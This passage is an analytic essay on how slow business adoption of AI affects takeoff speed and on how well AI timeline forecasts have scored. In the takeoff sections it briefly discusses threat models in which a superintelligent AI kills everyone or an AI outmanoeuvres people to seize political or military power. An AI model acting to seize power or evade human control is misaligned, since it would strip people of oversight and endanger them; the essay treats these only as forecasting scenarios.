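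The delays in the last column are rough judgements and assume that adoption continues at roughly its present speed. If sales stopped growing, even a Superhuman AI Researcher could come much later, because companies with heavy debts would have to cut their research. Anthropic's revenue is still growing so fast that its customers would have to change their behaviour sharply for its sales to stop growing.

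AI companies may learn to need less money and experience if they automate their own research before either runs short. If either runs short first, they will have to wait for slow adopters such as insurers and hospitals to take up AI. Slow adoption is therefore a much stronger argument against forecasts that AI will beat experts in every profession by 2028 than against forecasts that AI research will be automated by then.

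## What adoption lags do to the speed of takeoff

An AI company that builds a system able to do every remote job may have a far better one a year later, while most firms are still negotiating contracts for the first. Takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, would then be almost over before it had much effect on economic output.

### Measuring takeoff by output or by ability

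The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days, as AI Impacts recounts. These categories don't specify what has to change in that time.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year. At today's 2 to 3%, doubling takes 23 to 35 years, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be extremely fast by ordinary standards.

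Christiano expects a slow takeoff because developers can usually build a weaker version of a technology first, and he thinks a weaker version of human-level AI would have almost as large an effect. The most powerful systems would then arrive in a world that weaker ones had already transformed. This argument assumes that firms will use the weaker systems widely enough to double output before better ones replace them.

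The researcher Tom Davidson instead measures takeoff by what AI can do, whether or not any employer has used it. He estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year.

A simple example shows how much the lag alone can change the output measure. If a technology doubles output once everyone uses it, going from 10% to 90% adoption raises output from 1.1 to 1.9 times its old level. If it multiplies output by ten, the same spread raises output from 1.9 to 9.1 times the old level. Leaving out all other growth, the yearly rates are:

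| Output at full use | Spread takes ten years | Spread takes four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the old level | 5.6% a year | 14.6% a year |
| 10 times the old level | 17% a year | 48% a year |

The technology is equally capable in both columns, and a laboratory could have finished it on the same day. With the weaker technology, a ten-year lag reduces growth from a rate no large economy has sustained to one China has managed for decades. With the stronger technology, growth is close to the 20 to 30% that Cotra used to define transformative AI, even with a ten-year lag. If adoption follows a logistic curve, output would more than double during the fastest four years. A ten-year lag therefore can't keep a very powerful technology from showing up in economic statistics for long, unless something besides slow adoption limits its effect.

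### How slow adoption can make a takeoff count as fast

Slow adoption can also push the result of Christiano's test in the other direction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Christiano in a written discussion that he expects world output to stay on its trend "up until the world ends abruptly" when a superintelligent AI kills everyone (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). His reasons include the obstacles that economists cite when they argue for a gradual transition. Early AI might be good enough to drive cars, but regulators could still keep the cars off the road. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day helps little when most of the wait is for approval.

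If Yudkowsky is right about these obstacles, they will keep weaker AI from doubling the economy, so the four-year doubling won't come first. He agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that institutions will hold back early AI, but disagrees with them about whether a later AI could get around those institutions.

A comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano, works out where the line between slow and fast falls if AI's output simply adds to what people produce. Let people produce 1 unit a year and AI produce x, and let AI's output grow by a factor g each year. Total output then doubles within a year once

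1 + gx = 2(1 + x), or x = 1/(g − 2)

| Yearly growth in AI's output | AI's output when the one-year doubling starts (people = 1) | Growth in total output over the four years before |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 2.00 | 185% |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 98% |
| 5 times | 0.33 | 33% |
| 10 times | 0.13 | 13% |

Growth of about threefold in AI's output separates a slow takeoff from a fast one, because at that rate a little ordinary growth in human output is enough to complete the earlier doubling. If adoption lags hold AI's growth below that rate, the takeoff is slow. If they keep AI's output tiny until a system arrives that can bypass them, AI's output then grows much faster than threefold and the takeoff is fast.

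Anthropic's revenue was still growing almost fivefold a year in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue isn't the same as output, and few things keep growing that fast as they become a large part of the economy. But the takeoff would count as slow only if this growth slowed considerably before AI rivalled human output. The comment's estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff on this test rose from 30% to between 40 and 50%.

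### Kokotajlo's case against using GDP

Daniel Kokotajlo, now a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks people should stop using gross domestic product (GDP) to measure AI timelines or takeoff. For timelines, he cares most about what he calls the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. New AI abilities lead to both that loss and faster economic growth, but with different lags, and he thinks the point of no return will probably come first.

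Speeding up the world economy requires designing products, building factories and competing with established firms. Taking political or military power might require fewer people and less time. An AI that cost $1 million a day to run could advise a political faction, but it would be far too expensive to replace ordinary workers. A government could also keep its best AI secret, so it never affected sales.

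Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, but world growth didn't take off until the 19th century. One reader objected that growth in the leading countries was already unusual. Britain's population grew 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, compared with 0.14% in the five centuries before. Kokotajlo accepted that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure than the world's, but thought most of his argument still held.

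For takeoff, he would rather ask whether small failures give warning of large ones, whether people are alarmed, whether many different AI systems and developers exist, and how strange the world has become by the critical period. He describes two cases in which GDP gives the wrong answer:

- Firms take years to deploy each new AI. Impressive products and small accidents give everyone plenty of warning, but research speeds up before the economy does. When growth finally rises, it goes from 3% to 300% a year without stopping at 30%.
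- A government builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI quickly outmanoeuvres its opponents, but it is too expensive to transform the economy. Output later doubles in four years before it doubles in one.

GDP makes the first takeoff look fast and the second slow, although people had far more time to react in the first. Kokotajlo's conclusion depends on AI being able to seize power or help someone else do so. If companies only ever sell AI as a product and people stay in control of it, GDP is a more useful measure. Even then, inertia makes GDP less informative by lengthening the delay between a new AI ability and its effect on growth.

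### Cowen's reasons for expecting slow growth

Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to yearly growth. He says that none of his reasons come from pessimism about the models:

- *Cost disease.* When one sector becomes more productive, its products get cheaper and the slower sectors take up more of the economy. Many of those sectors are run or subsidised by governments, and he expects them to adopt AI slowly or use it badly.
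- *Human bottlenecks.* If AI produces good ideas for drugs ten times as fast, regulators' approvals will set the pace. Energy shortages and workers who hate AI could have a similar effect.
- *The weakest member of the team.* In some work the worst performer determines the result. People working with AI will soon be the worst performers, and much of a better model's extra intelligence will go to waste.
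- *History.* Electricity arguably took up to 40 years to spread. American growth has rarely been far from 2% a year, despite enormous changes in technology.
- *Market prices.* Investors know about AI, but prices in early 2025 didn't imply a rapid transformation.

Economic inertia accounts for only part of this list. A hospital can't use a drug until regulators approve it, however willing the hospital is. Cowen's estimate would still hold if every manager were eager to adopt AI, as long as regulation and power supply stayed the same.

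Cowen thinks that an extra half a percentage point of growth a year would make the world very different in a few decades. After 30 years, output would be about 16% higher than without AI, which is a large gain but far smaller than that of an industrial revolution. His historical argument is also weaker over a longer period, because growth accelerated sharply in the industrial revolution. Steady growth since then doesn't rule out another acceleration.

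### Citadel Securities on recursive adoption

In February 2026 Citrini Research published a fictional memo from June 2028, in which AI has displaced so many office workers that unemployment is 10.2% and American share prices have fallen 38%. Within days of the essay, which Fortune (2026) described as viral, the trading firm Citadel Securities responded with *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), which sums up the case against a sudden economic takeoff in one sentence: "Recursive capability does not imply recursive adoption."

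Citadel Securities argues that even if AI helps to build better AI, physical capital, energy, regulatory approvals and the pace of change inside organisations still limit how widely firms can use it. It expects adoption to follow an S-curve, levelling off as integration costs, regulation and less profitable uses slow it. It also found that the share of Americans who used AI for work every day had been surprisingly stable.

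Its other argument is that replacing office workers would take far more computing power than AI uses now, and the extra demand for chips and energy would raise the price of computing. If an AI does a task for $5 that a person does for $20, a fourfold rise in that price removes the reason to switch. Firms would then keep their staff for that task until chips became cheaper or the AI needed fewer of them.

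Capability and adoption are different things, but we can infer little from the evidence about how slow adoption will be. If adoption follows an S-curve, a technology that only a fifth of firms use is about to spread faster. Counts of daily users also leave out growth in how much each person uses AI. And AI companies, where automated research takes place, adopt their own models immediately.

### Weak links

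Economists describe Cowen's bottlenecks more exactly as production in which every part has to go well. Their example is the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed in 1986 when a rubber seal called an O-ring failed, although the rest of the shuttle worked. The economist Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), says an ordinary desk now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Office workers are not 100 million times more productive, because computers sped up only some of their work.

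The arithmetic is easiest with a job that takes 100 hours. If AI makes 80 of the hours ten times faster, the job takes 8 + 20 = 28 hours, and the whole is about 3.6 times faster. Further improvements to the same 80 hours soon stop helping:

| What AI does | Hours left | Speed of the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 1x |
| 80 hours of the work, ten times faster | 28 | 3.6x |
| The same 80 hours, 100 times faster | 20.8 | 4.8x |
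| The same 80 hours, instantly | 20 | 5x |
| 90 hours of the work, ten times faster | 19 | 5.3x |

Suppose AI cuts 80 hours of a 100-hour job to 8. The 20 hours it doesn't speed up grow from a fifth of the job to 71% of it, which is how cost disease arises. Extending the same speedup to ten more of those hours would then save more time than eliminating the 8 hours entirely.

#### Jones and Tonetti's model

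Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this idea to the whole economy. Output depends on many tasks, and either people or machines can do each one. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, at 0.3, so more of one task does little to make up for a shortage of another. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and the output of every other task stays the same, GDP is multiplied by:

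(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Tasks that machines do without limit | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All office and other cognitive work, a third of GDP | 19% | 50% | 238% |

In Jones and Tonetti's preferred case, unlimited free office work would raise GDP by less than a fifth. The estimate is this low partly because their formula holds the output of other tasks fixed, so it leaves out anything former office workers would produce in new jobs. It also leaves out new inventions, which they add in a fuller model where automation produces ideas that lead to more automation.

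In simulations of the fuller model, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075 if machines keep improving as they have across American business since 1950. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth is about 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. Income can't really become infinite, but the result means that nothing in the model stops growth from accelerating once machines can do every task.

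In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth is slow even though firms replace a worker with a machine as soon as the machine is cheaper. The transition is slow because people improve slowly at the tasks that remain. It would be slower still in a real economy, where firms also put off profitable changes. The results therefore support a slow economic transition, but not the premise that habit causes it.

#### How much weight the model can bear

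The choice between the two speeds changes the forecast more than the model's other details do, and past data can't settle which speed AI will follow. The past data are also uncertain, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge which ones machines were doing in each year, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, their lower bound for how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

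The model also assumes a fixed list of tasks. Firms can find new ways of doing an old task but can't drop it altogether, whereas real firms sometimes do. Email, for example, removed the need to sort and deliver many letters instead of making that work faster. An AI-run company might similarly avoid some weak links by dropping the meetings and reports that exist only to keep people informed.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement about growth to weak links. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor compares Jones's fastest scenario, which reaches 13% growth by 2040, with a personal forecast of at least 30%, which is higher because it expects earlier automation. If robots and AI can do nearly every task by 2035, few weak links will remain to slow growth. Forecasting slow growth therefore partly means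 forecasting that AI will be unable to do certain work for a long time.

### Ways around slow firms

#### New firms

Slow firms delay the economy's adoption of AI only while they keep their customers. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), a blogger's reply to Citadel Securities, accepts that existing organisations change slowly but asks why new ones wouldn't overtake them. If AI-run firms start with 1% of a market and double their share each year, they have 64% of it after six years, even if no existing firm changes anything. A survey that gave every firm equal weight could miss most of this shift, so the blogger suggests weighting adoption by market share.

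But established firms have often survived for a long time against better competitors. According to the same post, very productive and much less productive firms coexist in many industries. Amazon began selling books online in 1995, and 30 years later only about a sixth of American retail sales were online, even counting the old chains' online sales. Shops have locations that people like, and banks and hospitals have licences that a newcomer may wait years to get. New firms should overtake old ones soonest where the product is digital and customers can leave easily, as Chegg's did.

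#### AI that does the integration

AI could also make it easier for old firms to change. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, expects AI to become a "drop-in remote worker" that joins a company like a new employee, reads its documents and uses its existing software. Companies have to redesign their work around today's weaker AI, but he thinks they could use a drop-in worker almost immediately.

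Weak links also limit how much AI can speed up its own adoption. If reorganising a firm takes 24 months, 16 of them spent connecting software and rewriting procedures, an AI that does those parts ten times faster cuts the total to 9.6 months. People still need eight of those months to negotiate, approve and get used to the changes. Cutting the lag from two years to under ten months would make a large difference to growth, but an even better AI could save at most another 1.6 months unless people also let it make some of the decisions.

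#### Competition between states

Governments have their own reasons to adopt AI quickly. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now works for OpenAI, warns that countries slow to use AI may fall behind "in ways that will be difficult to reverse" (Osborne (2026), in *How countries can end the capability overhang*). OpenAI sells AI to governments, so it benefits if they believe him. But governments worry about rival armies whatever OpenAI tells them, and they can adopt AI for defence long before their schools or tax offices use it.

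Falling behind doesn't always lead a country to catch up. Poor countries have known for generations that they use modern technology less than rich ones, yet the gap has widened. Competition between states is more likely to speed up adoption in a few leading countries than across the whole world. Christiano's test uses world output, so it could be late to detect a takeoff in one of those countries.

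### When unused ability builds up

When AI improves quickly but adoption is slow, the gap between what AI can do and what people use it for grows. OpenAI calls this gap a "capability overhang", and its *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) estimates the size of the gap from how much reasoning text the models generate for different users, all on the same $20-a-month plan. Users at the 95th percentile got seven times as much as the median user, and OpenAI's own staff averaged 15 times as much. Among people who used the company's enterprise product every month, 19% had never tried its data analysis and 14% had never tried a reasoning model.

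These figures show that people use AI very unevenly, but they are a poor measure of waste, because a programmer with hard problems needs more reasoning than someone who wants recipes. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* criticises OpenAI for equating more reasoning with more productivity, and adds that OpenAI would gain most from heavier use.

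Whether unused ability leads to abrupt change depends on what happens to the lag. Let the amount that AI could add to output double every year, and let actual use be five years behind. If AI adds 0.5% to output now, it could already add 16% if firms made full use of it. The next two years could go in two ways:

| Lag two years from now | What AI then adds to output |
|---|---|
| Still five years | 2% |
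| One year | 32% |

If adoption lags capability by a constant five years, AI use grows as fast as AI capability did five years earlier. The stock of unused capability gets larger, but use jumps only if the lag shrinks. Firms then take up several years of accumulated progress at once, and the economy changes much faster than the technology does.

Aschenbrenner expects adoption lags to fall in this way and compares it to a sonic boom. He thinks firms will still be working out how to use intermediate models when drop-in AI workers arrive, and will skip straight to those workers. Repealing a law that kept AI out of medicine could have the same effect in that sector. Similarly, productivity in American factories surged in the 1920s after decades of slow electrification, although expensive labour also contributed.

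The jump would probably be smaller than in the table. Firms would all want computing power at once, which would raise its price, as Citadel Securities argues. Weak links would also limit the value of the extra AI work. Even if the rise from 0.5% to 32% took five years instead of two, it would add more than 5% to output in a typical year.

### Whether a slow transition gives people more time

*Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, reports that weak links could delay explosive growth by 75 years, and that humanity may therefore have time to deal with inequality, politics and the existential risks of AI. It is much more plausible that the delay would leave time to deal with inequality than with existential risks.

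Slow adoption gives workers and governments time to adjust. If AI removes 30% of the jobs in an occupation over 15 years, that is 2% of the original jobs a year, and employers can manage it by not replacing people who retire. Over four years it is 7.5% a year, and they would have to dismiss people. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) models a spiral that could follow, in which people who lose their jobs spend less, so other firms lose sales and replace more staff with AI to cut costs. When adoption is slow, new kinds of work and new policies have time to stop the spiral. Chen presents the model as a stress test rather than a forecast.

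The risks from AI may arrive before most firms adopt it. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but could speed up the harm. A firm has to improve nearly every step of its work to gain much, while an attacker needs to break only one. One person with an AI that is superhuman at programming could attack the financial system, even if every bank still used its old software.

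A slow economic transition helps with these risks only if people use the time to prepare, and it may make them less likely to do so. Someone who judges AI by growth or unemployment will see very little change while a few companies build systems far beyond human ability. If the adoption lag later shrinks, the first clear sign in the economic figures could come several years after preparation should have started.

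Visible change wouldn't guarantee a good response either. Christiano expects powerful AI to arrive when "everything is already going crazy", so people will at least have noticed. Yudkowsky doubts that this would help much. He points out that during the Covid pandemic, which nobody could overlook, the American drug regulator kept to its slow pace and governments didn't rush to build more vaccine factories.

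## Whether forecasters were too ambitious

According to the fifth premise of the argument from inertia, forecasters ignored slow adoption and therefore expected AI milestones too soon. Enough of their dates have now passed to check this. A forecast about AI can be wrong about:

- ability: what the best AI systems can do;
- adoption: how many people use them, for how much of their work, and what they pay;
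- social response: what governments, political campaigns and the public do about them.

If the premise is true, forecasters should have been roughly right about AI's abilities but expected adoption too early. A forecaster who wrongly expected AI to pass a coding test by mid-2025 misjudged its abilities. Customers' habits are a poor explanation for that mistake, because a developer can run the test before it has any customers.

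### AI 2027 and its revisions

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a fictional AI company that automates all its coding early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of that year. They chose 2027 because they thought it was the single most likely year. This is different from the median, the year by which a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the event will have happened. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and each year from 2028 to 2032 a 10% chance, 2027 is the most likely year but the median is 2030.

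Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and several of his co-authors had later ones. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander described the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, which means about one future in five would go faster. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says that the Guardian and other newspapers later compared the group's new medians with the year it had previously considered most likely, which made the delay look longer than it was.

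#### Why the dates moved back in 2025

There was a real delay as well. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new model that put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one. With every input at its middle value, two versions of the old model had given January 2027 and September 2028. The new model gave December 2031. The forecasters explained the five-year difference from the earlier of the two dates as follows:

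| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | About 2 years |
| Computing power and research staff grow more slowly | About 1 year |
| Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour | About 1 year |
| Other estimates, mostly of how fast AI moves on to longer tasks | About 1 year |

The old model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, progress would stay twice as fast indefinitely. In practice, each improvement makes the next one harder to find. The old model also overestimated the speed-up from partly automated coding, in part because of a programming error.

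None of the four changes accounts for customers adopting AI slowly. Slower growth in computing power comes closest, since weak sales could make investors cautious, but the forecasters were also thinking of limits on chip production, energy and recruitment. Even if weak sales explained all of that slower growth, they would account for only one of the five years.

Other forecasters who moved their dates back in 2025 also cited AI's abilities. In July, Lifland changed his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033 after correcting the group's model and seeing METR's trial, in which AI slowed programmers down. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research wrote that he had lowered his estimate of the chance of early automation because 2025 hadn't brought the unusually fast progress he had thought plausible.

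#### How the scenario scored

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario with what had happened. They estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace, so that a change the scenario placed 13 months after publication would take 20. Their comparison included these measures:

| Measure | Scenario | Outcome | What it tests |
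|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Ability |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18bn | About $20bn | Adoption |
| First AI company valued at $500bn | June 2025 | October 2025 | Investors' expectations |

Revenue, the measure closest to adoption, was slightly ahead of the scenario's forecast. Kokotajlo and his colleagues had also correctly expected AI personal assistants to have trouble attracting many users in 2025. They had therefore allowed for some slow adoption, and they weren't too optimistic about what customers would pay.

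Their largest technical error was overestimating how much AI would speed up AI research. At the end of 2025, they estimated that the speed-up had only reached about the level they had originally estimated for the start of the scenario. A commenter on the blog Second Thoughts quotes a calculation that put the speed-up at 17% of what they had predicted, and notes that the 65% figure mostly reflects benchmark scores and data-centre construction. A single figure for the pace of AI progress therefore hides large differences between the measures.

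In the scenario, AI progresses from automating coding to superintelligence between about 21 and 32 months after publication. At the 65% pace, this would happen between 32 and 49 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70 to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. Two of the clearest errors by then were about how society would respond. In the scenario, China's government brought the country's AI companies together by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. The largest error was about how important the public would consider AI, although the forecasters wondered whether they had chosen a poor survey to measure it.

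#### Why the dates moved forward in 2026

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They now thought the length of coding task AI could handle was doubling every four to four and a half months, rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the length of task an Automated Coder would have to complete with 80% reliability, from three years of a person's work to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

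Their August medians were November 2027 and January 2030. Starting in August, the group's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, the forecasters hadn't agreed on whether to allow for governments slowing AI down, so the August dates aren't exactly comparable with earlier ones.

Three months later, METR's study of Anthropic showed that even these forecasts had been too slow in one respect. Lifland and colleagues estimated from the study that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up at least that large by November. The speed-up put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027* on the measure that had been furthest behind.

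The group then forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to outdo top experts at virtually everything would arrive before 2028. Several simple extrapolations gave similar dates for the researcher:

- Continuing the recent rate of progress in research taste gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the forecasters allow for uncertainty about the inputs.
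- Continuing the growth in how much researchers say AI helps them gives mid-2028.
- Continuing the rise in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does gives late 2027.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three methods rely heavily on data from Anthropic. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thinks many forecasters were making changes they should have made months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI described their own pace.

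The recent changes are small beside those of the years before. These are the two forecasters' medians for AGI, by which they mean AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
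| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In 2018, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was around 2070. Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland made his median 29 years earlier, partly because AI improved much faster than he had expected on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. He then pushed it back by four years. Over the whole period, these forecasters have mostly brought their AGI dates closer, although a critic who looked only at 2025 would conclude that they keep having to postpone them.

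### Forecasts that were too slow about ability

Cotra's 2020 report, with its median of 2050, is probably the most influential forecast that now looks too slow. Scott Alexander reviewed it years later and found that Cotra had predicted companies' spending and the price of computing power quite well, according to a reader who quotes him in a comment under *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. But she had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the true figure was nearer 200%. Over five years, a 30% annual gain multiplies efficiency by 3.7, while a 200% gain multiplies it by 243.

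Her estimate came mainly from a study of AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. Researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for tasks like image recognition, but many remained for the newest AI systems. This led her to underestimate technical progress, so her date was too late.

Groups of forecasters made similar mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people on forecasts they made in 2022. Some were subject experts and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. The two groups did about equally well on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. But both thought AI was unlikely to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI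 and Google reached that standard in July 2025.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), another of the institute's projects, reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help substantially, by 2040. If the chance is the same each year, that is about 6% a year. AI solved one of these problems about a year later. One unlikely event is weak evidence by itself, but this one fits the pattern of the other mathematics forecasts.

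#### Cotra's predictions for 2026

Cotra has since made forecasts that come due within a year, which are easier to score. In January 2026, she predicted that by December the best AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours. The record at the time was just under five hours. By early March, her forecast already seemed clearly too cautious.

She also chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, and gave AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier one during the year and 20% for the harder one. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), she checked them in August:

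| Area | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: done in spirit |
| Video games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour story game: probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour game: not done |
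| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a film fit for a festival: not done |
| Organising | Plan a child's birthday party: unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests: not done |

Overall, she judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. The tasks were easy to specify, which probably made them easier for AI.

The birthday party shows why limited ability can be hard to tell apart from slow adoption. Cotra thought AI agents might already be able to plan one, but only with more preparation and expense than a parent would accept. If so, parents who send the invitations themselves aren't doing so out of inertia, even though AI could technically do the job. The wedding is a clearer case, because companies would profit from selling AI wedding planning. The absence of such a service suggests that AI still lacked the reliability and judgement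 for it.

### Forecasts of what customers would pay

Revenue forecasts test the fifth premise most directly, because they depend on people buying AI. In December 2024, Cotra predicted that a year later the leading AI companies would have annualised revenue of $17 billion. They had $30.5 billion.

Part of her error may have come from a bad starting figure. The survey organisers told her that revenue was $4.5 billion at the end of 2024, but it may have been $6.4 billion. Her forecast multiplied the starting figure by 3.8, which would have given about $24 billion from the higher base, still a fifth too low. In the same period she overestimated AI's scores on nearly every benchmark.

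Other survey respondents made the same two mistakes. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, they expected the best SWE-bench Verified score at the end of 2025 to be 88%, but it was 81%, and they underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half. They were too optimistic about ability and not optimistic enough about sales, which is the opposite of what the fifth premise implies.

Cotra predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together have annualised revenue of $110 billion in December 2026. Anthropic alone would reach about $100 billion if it kept up its third-quarter growth, and OpenAI had already passed $20 billion in 2025. Cotra has therefore probably underestimated revenue again.

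Some forecasters expected AI adoption too soon. In 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted that AI revenue would reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. *How did Leopold do*, a spring 2026 review of his predictions, called this his clearest miss because the best figure at the time was $60 billion. If Anthropic reaches $100 billion around the end of 2026, his prediction will have been about six months too early.

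Amodei made a similar mistake in March 2025, when he said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That October he said this was true inside Anthropic and at some of its customers. It was not true of programmers in general, though most of them could have bought the same model. Slow adoption explains much of the error here, but Amodei's prediction was about the whole profession. A prediction about Anthropic alone would have been much closer.

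In its larger forecast, which was about ability, Anthropic expected "powerful AI", smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all but argued that the prediction would probably fail. METR found in October 2026 that AI still needed people for the most important parts of training a model, so Anthropic's date looks too early for reasons other than slow adoption by customers.

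These results don't show that forecasters understood every kind of adoption. Revenue measures spending, and hardly any of the forecasters predicted how many firms would redesign their work or how much more those firms would produce. Someone who expected AI to raise national productivity sharply by 2026 would have been too early, but none of the forecasts above depended on such a rise.

### Kokotajlo's scenario from 2021

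Kokotajlo did make a cautious prediction about economic growth in an earlier scenario, *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and described each year up to 2026. He expected AI assistants to become useful in 2026 and investors to invest heavily in new AI products, but he didn't expect world economic growth to speed up by then.

Much of what he wrote about the technology turned out well. He expected companies to turn text predictors into chatbots, and then have them write notes to themselves before answering. He also expected developers to combine several AI systems into what he called bureaucracies, in which one system calls on another or checks its work. That is close to how AI agents work today. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) sorted his predictions for the first three years:

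| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The grader spent only about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition, so the exact counts aren't very reliable. Kokotajlo's technical claims were more accurate than his claims about society, and he tended to underestimate what AI would be able to do.

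His largest mistake was about propaganda. He expected that governments and campaigns would use AI to change people's opinions on a huge scale, and that the internet would eventually split into separate territories with their own censors, including a Christian one with its own email and payment systems. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say his social ones were mostly wrong even about the direction of change. They take this as a sign that society's response to AI is much harder to predict than the technology.

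Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he usually explains the mistake by saying that governments, companies and parties were slower to use AI for bad purposes than he had feared. That would be a form of inertia, but he said he was no longer sure of this explanation. Technology companies also became less interested in policing political speech, so their opponents had much less reason to build separate networks.

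Collier asked whether he had underestimated how long things take in the physical world, since he had expected new chip factories to end the shortage in 2024. He accepted the mistake about factories but denied that he had generally overestimated AI's spread. He had predicted hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users by 2026, and there are now more than a billion. His mistake about factories wasn't about inertia, because a chip factory takes years to build even when its customers have already placed their orders.

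### Self-driving cars

People who think AI forecasts are always too early often mention self-driving cars. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Google's project, now called Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car.

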